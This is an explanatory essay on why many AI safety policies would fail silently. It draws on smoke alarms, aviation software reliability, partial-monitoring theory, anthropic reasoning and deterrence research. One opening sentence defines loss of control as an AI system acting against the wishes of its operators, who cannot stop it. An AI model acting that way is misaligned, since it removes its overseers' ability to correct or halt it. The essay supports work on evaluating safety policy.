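# Which AI safety policies would produce observable evidence of failure, and which never would

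## What does it mean for a safety policy to fail visibly?

AI safety policies are the laws, company rules and technical safeguards that governments and developers adopt to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Most of them address large-scale misuse (someone gets a model to help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack), theft (someone copies the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and can then run it without its developer's safeguards) or loss of control (a system acts against the wishes of the people running it, and they cannot stop it). In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) quotes the scale of harm that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had in mind in its first safety framework: "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Kasirzadeh reads that framework as an attempt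 to estimate the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe. A company has to infer that risk from how its model does on test tasks and what hired testers get it to do.

If a policy is meant to prevent an event without precedent, the absence of that event doesn't show that the policy works. The policy may be useless but untested because no one has attacked yet, or the danger may have been smaller than feared. A transport ministry can compare road deaths before and after a seat-belt law, but a regulator guarding against an unprecedented event has only zeros to compare. Airlines have moved some way towards the same position. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) describes the industry as becoming a victim of its own success, because fewer accidents leave less to learn from. Noam Kolt, writing on large-scale AI harms in the *Washington University Law Review* (2024), asks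 which institutions could give reliable feedback on whether a given way of governing AI is working. An institution can do so only if a failing policy produces some observation that a working one would not.

### Following the rule, doing the job, lowering the risk

Some laws, such as California's SB 53, require AI developers to publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities a company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Such a law can fail at the level of *compliance*, meaning that a company does not follow it. If a company publishes no framework, anyone can find that out online.

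It can also fail in its *mechanism*, when the company follows the rule but the rule does not do its job. Lawmakers want the framework to make the company catch dangerous models and hold them back. If the company's tests are too weak to catch them, it can still publish the framework on its website, and a reader has little to distinguish it from the framework of a company with good tests. Kasirzadeh gives a reason to expect weak tests. Much of the testing is red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and the result depends on the skill and inventiveness of those people, which real attackers may exceed. Kolt adds that people observe only the capabilities they test for, so a limited set of tests can produce a clean record.

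A policy can also fail in its *outcome*. The company's tests are sound and it holds back what it should, but the risk does not fall because the danger comes from elsewhere. Kasirzadeh gives the example of an adversary who combines several models, each of which evaluators have shown to be safe alone. In that case, no single company's framework has failed by its own standards.

So one statute can fail visibly on compliance and silently on mechanism and outcome. Aviation gives some reason not to treat compliance, which anyone can check, as a proxy for the other two. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish between checking that a critical system's requirements cover the hazards and checking that the finished system meets those requirements. They know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a system failing to meet its safety requirements. Investigators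 have traced the failures to the requirements instead. The worst example they give is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose design did not deal with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. An auditor who only checked the aircraft against its requirements would probably have passed it.

### Four classes of failure

A failure's visibility is separate from its level. A *visible failure* produces a signal in ordinary operation, before any catastrophe, as when a company misses a publication deadline. A *test-dependent failure* produces a signal only if someone deliberately tests the policy, just as a fire door that has rusted shut looks normal until someone pushes it. With a *late failure*, the first signal is the catastrophe itself or a chance discovery years afterwards. A *silent failure* looks the same as success in every available observation.

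The word "available" means that a policy's class depends on who has access and what instruments they have, as well as on the policy itself. For example, an inspector with the right to enter a building and push the doors can turn a late failure into a test-dependent one, even though the doors have not changed.

What separates the classes is a comparison statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Take any observation and ask how probable it is if the policy is failing, then how probable it is if the policy is working, and divide:

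likelihood ratio = P(observation if failing) ÷ P(observation if working)

An observation is evidence of failure if its likelihood ratio is well above 1, and evidence of success if the ratio is well below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, even a striking observation is not evidence either way. The updated odds of failure are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio. For example, a 20% chance of failure corresponds to prior odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

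An observation can be striking but worthless as evidence. American pilots can file confidential reports of dangerous incidents with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA manages. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, notes that the number of reports changes with pilots' incentives to file them, so it isn't a reliable guide to underlying safety. A sudden, alarming rise in reports could come from worse flying or from more candid pilots, and without knowing which is more likely, nobody can justify a likelihood ratio far from 1.

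### A smoke alarm that has never sounded

A household owns one smoke alarm. It has never gone off. How worried should the household be?

In an American survey reported in Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *NFPA highlights importance of working smoke alarms in U.S. homes* (2024), about 16% of homes that believed all their alarms worked found a fault in at least one on testing, and 33% of households admitted that they never test. Testing will not have found every fault, though. *Home Fire Deaths and Smoke Alarm Fact Sheet*, from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), attributes 80% of the cases in which alarms stayed silent in home fires from 2005 to 2009 to power problems, mostly missing or dead batteries. Dirt and bad placement account for a few per cent each, and pressing a test button will not reveal bad placement. If the button finds four faults in five, then 16% found implies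 roughly 20% in all. This estimate is crude because it treats every home as having one alarm, but it is close to the failure rate in real fires. According to NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, battery alarms sounded in 81% of the fires large enough to trigger them, which leaves 19% in which they did not.

Assume also that a working alarm fails to sound 1% of the time when someone presses the button, because they press it badly. These assumptions give the following results.

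| Observation | Chance if the alarm is faulty | Chance if it works | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a fault: 20% before, then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence through a year without smoke | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Someone presses the button: no sound | 80% | 1% | 80 | 95% |
| Someone presses the button: it sounds | 20% | 99% | 0.2 | 5% |

A dead battery in a smoke alarm is a test-dependent failure. Even ten years without a fire would not change a household's estimate of the chance that the alarm is faulty. Pressing the test button once changes that estimate to 95% if the alarm stays silent, or 5% if it sounds.

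If the same household has a bad toaster, the kitchen might fill with enough smoke that a working alarm would have a 90% chance of sounding at some point in the year. A silent year would then be 10 times as likely with a broken alarm as with a working one (100% versus 10%), so silence would raise the chance of a fault from 20% to 71% without anyone touching the test button. Small, frequent provocations make the failure visible, but they also cause nuisance alarms, which the NFPA says are the leading reason people disconnect their smoke alarms.

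The 5% that remains after a successful press consists of alarms with faults the button cannot detect. If the alarm is on the wrong ceiling, the family may well discover this only when there is a fire, which makes it a late failure. If owning an alarm has made them so careless with candles that their risk is no lower than before, that is a silent failure at the level of outcome, because they cannot observe how the same family would have lived without an alarm.

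The NFPA could calculate its 81% figure because the United States has enough home fires to compile statistics on them. A single household could not have worked it out from its own experience. People who make policy to prevent AI catastrophe have the same problem as the household, because there is no national record of such catastrophes to consult.

### How soon, to whom, and in time for what

Evidence with a high likelihood ratio can still be useless, most often because it arrives too late. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) cites an IBM figure of 181 days for the average time to discover a data breach, with another 60 to resolve it. That gives thieves about six months to do damage before anyone notices. The true average delay must be somewhat longer, since the figure excludes breaches that nobody ever discovers.

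It also matters who sees the signal. Analysts at the Aviation Safety Reporting System noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. This was strong evidence that the rule was failing, because pilots who obeyed it were not protected. According to Tamuz, the information did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, and they took no corrective action until after several accidents. Sometimes the signal does not even reach an analyst. Tamuz also describes two aircraft that came dangerously close over La Guardia Airport in New York. Controllers did not report the event because it fell outside the formal definition of an operational error.

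It also matters whether evidence of failure appears while someone can still act on it. In 2016 thieves tried to take nearly a billion dollars from Bangladesh's central bank with fraudulent payment orders. According to van Steen and colleagues, an employee at Deutsche Bank saw "foundation" spelled "fandation" in one of the orders and asked about it, which prevented further losses of about $850 million to $870 million. If someone had spotted the misspelling a month later, it would have been equally good evidence of fraud, but the money would have been gone.

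### When experience misleads

People usually find out whether something works by trying it and watching what happens. This goes wrong in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a *wicked* learning environment, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a *kind* one, feedback is plentiful and accurate, and it connects each outcome to the judgment that led to it. The Learning Spy blog post *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes Hogarth's examples of a kind and a wicked environment: a weather forecaster, who soon learns whether it rained, and an emergency-room physician, who sees how patients respond in the first hours but rarely hears what happened to them afterward.

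Misleading feedback is worse than missing feedback, which at least leaves people aware of their ignorance. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) opens with the example of an early twentieth-century New York physician who had a reputation for spotting typhoid early by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions always came true because he was carrying the infection between patients on his hands. Each confirmed diagnosis made him more confident, but none was evidence of skill, since his patients would have fallen ill whether or not he could detect typhoid by touch.

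Hogarth and colleagues explain wickedness as a mismatch between the cases people learn from and the cases they must judge. Their example is a personnel manager who selects applicants by a test and sees how those hired turn out, but not how those rejected would have done. If good candidates stop applying and nobody tells the manager, the test's good record comes from a different group of applicants than the current one. A company that has tested several generations of AI models without mishap may be in the same position when the next generation is far more capable. Hogarth and colleagues warn that a larger sample might not help when the mismatch is systematic.

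A screening policy can make two kinds of error. *Wrongful clearance* lets a dangerous model or action through, and *needless restriction* blocks one that would have been safe. Kasirzadeh worries about wrongful clearance, rightly given the stakes, but it at least puts the model into use, where somebody may notice a problem, conceivably before a disaster. A needlessly blocked model is like the rejected applicants, in that nobody sees how it would have performed. Its developer will complain, but a developer whose model really was dangerous would very likely complain too, so the complaint has a likelihood ratio near 1 and is little evidence of a mistake. Needless restriction can also perpetuate itself. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people who have one bad early experience with an option avoid it afterwards and so never discover that the experience was a fluke.

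*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) is the classic treatment of what organisations can do when the events they most need to learn from hardly ever happen. It reviews two strategies, which are to experience the rare event more richly or to simulate the experience. *Experiencing Rare and Unusual Events Richly* (Beck and Plowman, 2009) sets out what richness involves. Members of the organisation ask what an event means while it is still unfolding, collect interpretations from many different people, and air their disagreements about which outcomes were good. One event can then yield many lessons, some of them in conflict.

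Detailed accounts suit near misses, events that could have led to serious harm but did not. Van Steen and colleagues point out that a cyberattack can break through several defences and still do no damage because another happened to hold. Recording only "no harm" loses the information about which defences failed. But an organisation may learn from a single near miss exactly how its safeguards failed and still have little idea whether they fail once a year or once a century.

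Simulation can supply rates, at least in the laboratory. When Hogarth and Soyer let people watch the outcomes of a chance process one after another, the participants judged quite accurately on problems that people typically get wrong. But the experimenters had built the process and knew its probabilities. A government that rehearses the theft of an AI model has to guess how thieves would behave. If it guesses wrong, its officials will be practising on the wrong cases, much like the personnel manager whose applicants have changed.

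## How much does a year without a catastrophe tell us?

A year without an AI catastrophe is slight evidence that a safety policy works, because quiet years are a little more common under a policy that works than under one that doesn't. It is still better evidence than a smoke alarm's silence in a house without smoke, which gives no information about whether the alarm works.

Suppose that a catastrophe has the same probability p in every year, and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n years in a row is

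P(no event in n years) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If the risk of a catastrophe is 2% a year, the probability of a decade without one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Even over 34 years, which is most of a career in government, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is about 50%.

### The rule of three

The same formula also works backwards. After n quiet years, how high could the annual risk have been? By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

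p ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, if n years pass without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on its annual probability is about 3/n. A century without one puts the bound at about 3%, and getting it below 1% takes about 300 years. The approximation is rough for short records. After ten years it gives 30%, while the exact answer is 26%.

The bound only shows which levels of risk the record excludes. A decade without a catastrophe doesn't mean that the annual risk is near 26%, since such a decade would be certain if there were no risk and would happen about 60% of the time if the annual risk were 5%. But it is strong evidence against an even chance of catastrophe each year, because at that risk a decade would pass without one only about once in a thousand times.

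### A policy that halves the risk

Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 2% a year without a policy. The policy either halves the risk to 1% or has no effect, and a government wants to know which. It waits ten years, and no catastrophe occurs.

Ten years without a catastrophe had a probability of 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 if the policy works and 0.817 if it does nothing. The likelihood ratio, inverted here so that numbers above 1 favour success, is 0.904 ÷ 0.817, or about 1.1. An official who initially gave the policy a 50% chance of working should now give it 52.5%.

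Each further quiet year multiplies the ratio by 0.99 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.0102. A ratio of 10 would be fairly strong evidence. To reach it, the government needs n quiet years, where 1.0102ⁿ = 10, so n = ln 10 ÷ ln(0.99 ÷ 0.98), or about 227 years.

| Quiet years | Probability if the policy halves the risk | Probability if it does nothing | Ratio in favour of the policy | Belief that it works, starting from 50% |
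|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 1.01 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.817 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 50 | 0.605 | 0.364 | 1.7 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.133 | 2.8 | 73% |
| 227 | 0.102 | 0.010 | 10 | 91% |

The government probably won't get its 227 quiet years even if the policy works, since at 1% a year the chance of such a run is only about 10%. More likely a catastrophe comes first, and the bare fact of it would also be weak evidence. In any given year a catastrophe is twice as likely under a useless policy as under a working one, so it would move an official from 50% to 67% in favour of "useless". (An inquiry into how it happened might settle the matter, but that is a different and much richer observation.)

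Even if a policy removed the risk completely, it would take 114 quiet years to reach a ratio of 10, because most years would be quiet at a 2% annual risk anyway. The size of the original risk matters far more than how much the policy reduces it. If the policy cut a risk of 20% a year to 10%, 20 quiet years would be enough. Someone who claims that catastrophe is imminent without a policy could therefore see that claim tested within their working life. Waiting is a poor test of the claim that the annual risk is a percent or two, which would still be alarming for an event that kills millions.

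All of this assumes that the risk stays the same, which is hard to believe for AI. Suppose the risk without a policy starts at 0.1% a year and doubles annually as models become more capable. The first five years then have a 96.9% chance of passing without a catastrophe. A policy that halved the risk throughout would raise that to 98.5%, so five years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the policy worked. Without the policy, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in the next five years would be only 29%. Anyone who assumed a constant risk based on the first five years would badly underestimate the risk in the next five. The risk might also fall, if defences improve faster than attacks, and then the past record would overstate the current risk. In both cases, the earlier years are still some evidence about the current risk, but nobody can say how much without a theory of how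 the risk is changing, and years without a catastrophe aren't enough to produce that theory.

### Engineers with the same problem

Engineers faced this problem decades ago because they had set safety targets that no test could check. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites the best-known target, which is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation for civil airliners. This target is less extreme than it sounds, because it still leaves about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft is likely to have many critical systems.

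Suppose a tester starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate, then watches it run for some time without failing. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the tester may conclude that the program has even odds of running that long again without failing. A thousand hours without a failure justifies even odds of another thousand. To justify even odds of a billion hours, the tester would have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

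They concede that no real tester starts without any prior beliefs, so they also consider one who has some. In one of their examples, a tester who sees 1,000 hours without a failure can conclude that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours only if the tester already gave it a 46% chance, so the test supplied very little of the final confidence. By the same reasoning, a minister who feels sure after ten years without a catastrophe that a policy has brought the annual risk below 0.1% must have got that assurance from something other than those ten years.

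A developer's good record doesn't supply the missing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method of building software that has met its safety target in all n projects so far. If we start with no knowledge of how often the method succeeds, the chance that the next project meets its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, so the next project still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. The calculation also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

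NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long a tester should expect to wait for a single failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, the wait would average 1,141,550 years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. One failure is too few for a reliable estimate, and waiting for three would take 342 years with 10,000 copies. If the failure rate changes over time, they add, even more testing is needed, because the tester has to estimate the rate at each moment instead of one overall rate.

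Combining safeguards could make a very low failure rate testable, but only if the safeguards fail independently. If each of two independent safeguards misses one attack in a hundred, together they miss one in ten thousand, and a tester can check one in a hundred. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of the same program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain why separately written programs might do this. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version is more likely to defeat another. To check independence directly, the tester has to wait for joint failures, which are very rare in a good system, so the original problem remains. Bloomfield and Rushby think that diverse safeguards probably make a system significantly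 safer, but that it is very hard to say by how much.

Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system handles only one input a day and a tester can run each case in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. A tester can sometimes do this with one part of an AI policy, for example by running years of attempted misuse through a request filter in an afternoon, but nobody can test the policy's effect on the world at high speed.

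Self-driving cars can be tested over a very large number of miles, but *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that developers could not establish by test driving alone that their cars were safe enough to release. Americans in 2013 suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three again (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million), a developer would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fleet does no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

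That is the easiest case, in which nobody dies. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. By then the comparison would be meaningless, because human drivers are, in Kalra and Paddock's words, a "moving target". Their death rate has fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

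The same fleet would need only two months to show that it causes no more injuries than human drivers, provided it caused none in that time, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Frequent harms are easy to measure, but we can use them to judge rare harms only if both follow the same pattern. That may be roughly true for cars. For AI, a fall in chatbot-assisted fraud would be poor evidence about engineered pandemics, which involve different people and different obstacles.

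Engineers still fly aircraft and run reactors, so they must get their confidence from something besides a clean record. One source is arguments about how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. An engineer can answer that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material, which is much stronger than any estimate that an explosion is unlikely. Engineers can also avoid relying on extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini report that under British nuclear guidelines, a plant's designers can never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems, so they have to add separate protection. In other cases, engineers lack grounds for such confidence. The guidelines for certifying airliner software set no numerical limit on software errors, because available methods could not verify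 one. Certifiers can't observe the outcome, so they check compliance with requirements for good practice and documentation.

We mostly can't use our understanding of how today's AI works to argue that it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby note that protection against extreme risks requires failure rates of about one per billion hours, but AI evaluation has no theory for turning test results into a numerical level of confidence. Whether enough testing could supply such a theory is a question about forecasting rare behaviour, which belongs with testing before release.

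### When more feedback doesn't help

If a working policy and a failing one produce any signal at different rates, and the world doesn't change, an observer who waits long enough will be able to tell them apart, even if it takes a million years. In other cases waiting never helps, and a branch of learning theory called *partial monitoring* identifies exactly which cases these are.

*Partial monitoring* (Bartók, Foster and colleagues, 2013) studies a game with many rounds. In each round, a learner picks an action and the environment picks an outcome. Together, these determine a loss, which is hidden from the learner, and a signal, which the learner sees. The learner knows from the start which loss and signal go with each combination. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss it would have had from always playing the best single action, chosen with hindsight. If regret grows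 more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, which is a reasonable definition of learning.

Every such game with finitely many actions and outcomes is trivial, easy, hard or hopeless, depending on how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, T. In trivial games one action is always best and regret is zero. Regret grows roughly as the square root of T in easy games and as T to the power 2/3 in hard games. Ignoring constants, regret after 10,000 rounds is about 100 in an easy game and 460 in a hard one. In hopeless games regret grows in proportion to T, so the learner does as badly per round at the end as at the beginning.

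A game is hopeless when it fails a condition that Bartók and colleagues call *global observability*. To compare two actions, the learner has to estimate the difference between their losses. The condition holds if every signal of every action can be assigned a number so that, for any outcome, the numbers for the signals it would produce add up to that difference. The learner can then estimate the difference by trying the actions and averaging. If no such numbers exist, there are two possible worlds with different best actions in which each action produces the same signals at the same rates. The learner then cannot tell which world is real, however much data it collects.

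The smallest example in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) has two actions and two outcomes. It fits an AI company that can afford to watch either its staff or its network, but not both. The company doesn't notice a failed theft, and a successful one leaves the original model in place because the thief only copies it.

| | The thief is an insider | The thief is an outsider |
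|---|---|---|
| The company watches its staff | Loss 0, no signal | Loss 1, no signal |
| The company watches its network | Loss 1, no signal | Loss 0, no signal |

Suppose there are 100 attempts, and the thieves are either all insiders or all outsiders. Every choice that is right in one case is wrong in the other, so the company's losses in the two cases add up to 100 whatever it does. It therefore loses at least 50 in at least one case, while making the right choice every time would have lost nothing. With 1,000 attempts, that minimum loss would be 500.

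Lattimore and Szepesvári also show that the game is no longer hopeless if the learner has a third action that reveals the outcome, such as a forensic audit that identifies who is trying to get in. This is true even if an audit costs as much as a theft. The company runs occasional audits to find out which kind of thief it faces, and otherwise watches the right place. So whether a game is hopeless depends on the available actions, and adding one test can let the learner find out something it would never learn by waiting.

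The condition can fail even when feedback is plentiful. A larger example from Bartók and colleagues has six outcomes, and the learner can identify all of them except the fifth and sixth, which look alike. The first action is better by 5 in the first outcome, while the second is better by 3 in the fifth and by 5 in the sixth. Suppose that 45% of rounds show the first outcome and 55% show the ambiguous signal. If the ambiguous rounds are all the fifth outcome, the first action is better overall, but if they are all the sixth, the second is. The learner knows the exact outcome of 45% of rounds and still can't tell which action to choose. A regulator who received a full report of every minor incident, but could not tell serious incidents from disastrous ones, might be in the same position.

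The theory assumes a correct table of losses and signals for every possible world, and thousands of rounds to play. No regulator has either, so a problem classed as learnable may not be learnable in practice. The "hopeless" classification is more reliable in practice. If someone who knew the whole table and could play forever would not learn which action is better, a regulator with the same signals won't either.

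By this standard, the policy that might halve a 2% risk can still be tested. If it works, catastrophes would occur less often with it than without it, and people would eventually notice the difference, as long as some survived the catastrophes.

### Catastrophes that leave nobody to count them

People usually estimate natural risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes by counting past events. *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), by Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, argues that this method gives distorted estimates. People can only do the counting on a planet where humans survived, so their historical record never includes human extinction and contains unusually few catastrophes.

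Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each face a 50% chance of a disaster that kills everyone nine times out of ten. On average, disaster strikes 500 planets and people survive on 50 of those, so 550 planets still have inhabitants. Only 50 of the 550, or 9%, have a disaster in their records. If the survivors pooled their records, they would estimate the risk at 9% instead of 50%, and a deadlier disaster would make their estimate even lower.

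The philosopher Teruji Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that no one could discover certain histories in their own past, but denies that this biases estimates of risk. The forum essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* also argues against correcting for the effect, though its author claims to be extremely uncertain. A second group of planets shows how the correction could be a mistake. Suppose there are 1,000 mild planets, where the chance of the same disaster is only 5%. Of these, 950 escape it, compared with 500 of the dangerous ones. Someone on a planet with a clean record, who doesn't know which kind it is, can reason that 950 of the 1,450 planets with clean records are mild, so the odds are 1.9 to 1 that theirs is mild. A distant astronomer who watched one planet through a telescope and saw nothing happen to it would reach the same odds, so the inhabitants have no bias to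 correct.

Proponents of the anthropic shadow reply that the inhabitants could not have observed their own extinction, so they should take their existence for granted and ask only what survivors see. Among survivors, 91% of those on dangerous planets have clean records, as do 99.5% of those on mild ones. A clean record is then only 1.09 times as likely on a mild planet as on a dangerous one, so it is almost no evidence of which kind the inhabitants live on. The dispute is over whether people may treat the fact that they are alive as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests that they may. A prisoner who finds that fifty marksmen have all missed could not have observed his own death, but he would be foolish not to suspect that they missed on purpose.

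The case for counting survival as evidence is even stronger when judging a policy, because the judges are already alive when the policy begins. They can write down in advance that ten years of survival has a probability of 0.904 if the policy works and 0.817 if it doesn't, and then check the outcome. The dispute over whether survival counts applies only to catastrophes that would kill everyone, since a disaster that killed a million people would leave plenty of survivors to record it. Even for extinction, the answer makes little difference over a decade, because ten years of survival has a likelihood ratio of 1.1 if we reject the anthropic shadow and 1 if we accept it completely.

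## How have researchers tried to measure attacks that were deterred?

Some policies work by *deterrence*, which means preventing an act by making the actor, such as a thief or a hostile government, expect failure or punishment. When deterrence succeeds, the defender sees exactly what it would have seen if nobody had ever considered attacking. The would-be attacker knows it was deterred but has little reason to tell anyone.

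Political scientists distinguish two kinds of deterrence. *General deterrence* keeps a rival from seriously considering a challenge, so no crisis arises. *Immediate deterrence* is the attempt to stop a particular attack that a rival is already threatening. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) point out that general deterrence has already failed by the time a crisis breaks out. Researchers who wanted to count successes began with immediate deterrence because crises leave evidence that historians can find, such as ultimatums and troop movements. General deterrence leaves no such evidence, although most security policies depend on it.

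### Thirty-four successes, or two

In *What Makes Deterrence Work* (1984), the political scientists Huth and Russett examined 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state threatened another and a third state tried to deter the attack. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties to the state it was protecting, and when the local military balance favoured the defender. A formal alliance made no systematic difference. They later revised the list to 58 cases and counted 34 of them (59%) as successes.

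Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, re-examined the historical cases and disputed most of them. According to Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, they accepted only 10 of the cases as deterrence encounters, with at most two successes among them.

Huth and Russett defined successful deterrence in nearly the same way as Lebow and Stein: an attacker considers attacking, a defender commits itself to resist, and the attacker holds back because of that commitment. The two pairs disagreed about how to tell whether the attacker was considering an attack. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour, such as threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein wanted historical evidence of intent, because they thought governments move troops for many reasons. They concluded that Germany never seriously considered attacking France over Morocco in 1911, and that Iraq's threat to Kuwait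 in 1961 was probably a bluff. If so, there was no attack to deter in either case, and neither counts as a deterrence success.

Huth and Russett (1990) replied in *Testing Deterrence Theory* that no such documents are available for a number of the cases. They also objected that keeping only the attackers with serious intentions biases the sample.

Researchers can disagree about whether deterrence succeeded even when the outcome of a crisis is well known. Lebow and Stein note that an earlier study scored the Berlin blockade of 1948 as a failure of American deterrence, while Huth and Russett scored it as a success. The Soviet Union blockaded the city but did not go to war. Huth and Russett say such differences arise because they looked at the use of military force, while the earlier study covered other kinds of action.

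### The crises that never began

Fearon thought both sides had misunderstood what a success rate in crises can measure. States decide whether to start a crisis partly by guessing how the defender will respond.

He argues that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down looks weak at home. An opportunist, who wants an easy gain without a war, will therefore avoid threatening a state that seems likely to fight, and only a determined challenger will threaten it. So if a crisis begins despite the defender's reputation for resolve, the challenger has probably already taken resistance into account, and a further warning is unlikely to change its mind. If the defender looks irresolute, opportunists will make threats, and even a warning they only half believe may make them back down.

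Suppose two defenders each face 100 rivals, 10 determined and 90 opportunistic. The figures are invented, but they follow Fearon's logic.

| | Rivals expect the defender to fight | Rivals doubt that the defender will fight |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals who start a crisis | 10 determined | 10 determined, 60 opportunists |
| Rivals who back down when warned | 3 determined | 2 determined, 54 opportunists |
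| Success rate in crises | 3 of 10, or 30% | 56 of 70, or 80% |
| Attacks | 7 | 14 |

Someone who studied only the crises would conclude that the second defender is much better at deterrence, though it suffers twice as many attacks. The first defender mainly succeeded by deterring 90 opportunists, who do not appear in any archive because they never challenged it. Its warnings are also slightly more effective against determined rivals (three back down instead of two). Its success rate in crises is lower because almost all the challengers it faces are determined rivals.

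This would explain the dispute. Lebow and Stein dropped cases in which the threats were not very credible. If Fearon is right, those cases were more likely to involve opportunists, so dropping them should lower the success rate, as it did. The lower rate doesn't show that threats rarely work.

Fearon's historical examples fit the pattern. In 1914 Austria expected Serbia to reject its ultimatum. Serbia's almost immediate mobilisation was a very believable sign that it would fight, but Austria had expected this and attacked anyway. In 1903 Germany used gunboats to press Venezuela to pay its debts, after inquiries in Washington suggested that the United States was unlikely to interfere. Germany accepted arbitration when the Americans concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, although it is doubtful that Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war.

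Two well-chosen crises can't establish a general rule, but Fearon (1994) had earlier tested the argument on all 58 of Huth and Russett's cases in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*. Contrary to the usual view, the argument predicts that a defender's warnings during a crisis will fail more often when the defender obviously has a lot at stake. The results mostly fit this prediction, except for one variable. Signorino and Tarar (2006) built the sequence of choices into their statistical model, because an ordinary regression on strategic choices has the same problem as one that omits an important variable. Many of their findings contradicted earlier studies.

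Researchers also have to decide what counts as successful deterrence, which better statistics can't settle. For example, a defender might threaten war and then make its small ally hand over a province. Fearon argues that the classical theory offers no way to classify such a case, because it covers only whether the challenger attacks and leaves out what the challenger might have extracted by bargaining. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* addresses this by adding compromise as a third outcome.

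### Executions and the murder rate

International crises may be too rare to study in this way, but researchers also can't tell whether executions deter murder, even though they have far more data. The United States has thousands of murders every year, and its states differ in whether they have the death penalty and how often they use it. The National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012) reviewed more than three decades of studies, some of which found that executions save many lives and others that executions increase murders. It concluded that the research could not show whether capital punishment raises, lowers or has no effect on the murder rate. A 1978 report from the council had reached much the same conclusion.

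One reason is that none of the studies accounted for the severity of the other punishments for murder. A murderer who escapes execution usually gets a long prison sentence, often life without parole, so a useful study would measure how much execution deters beyond that. If states with the death penalty also hand out harsher prison sentences, the deterrence may come from those sentences.

The studies also lacked information about what potential murderers believe. Many assumed that people respond to the true risk of execution, which even specialists have trouble calculating. States had executed only 15% of the people sentenced to death since 1976, and courts had reversed many of the other sentences. The results depended heavily on how researchers measured the risk, and there was no good reason to prefer one measure to another. Other studies looked at whether murders changed when executions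 rose above or fell below their trend. That approach works only if potential murderers are aware of the trend and see the same one the researchers drew.

Researchers filled these gaps with assumptions, such as that the death penalty has the same effect in every state, or that states adopt their punishments as if at random. Better data would remove some of the guesswork, but nobody can observe how many murders a state would have had in the same years under different laws. The committee recommended methods with weaker assumptions, which might yield only a range for the effect. It also warned against treating the lack of evidence as a sign that the death penalty doesn't deter, since a study that finds no significant effect may have been unable to detect one.

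### Motive, means and opportunity

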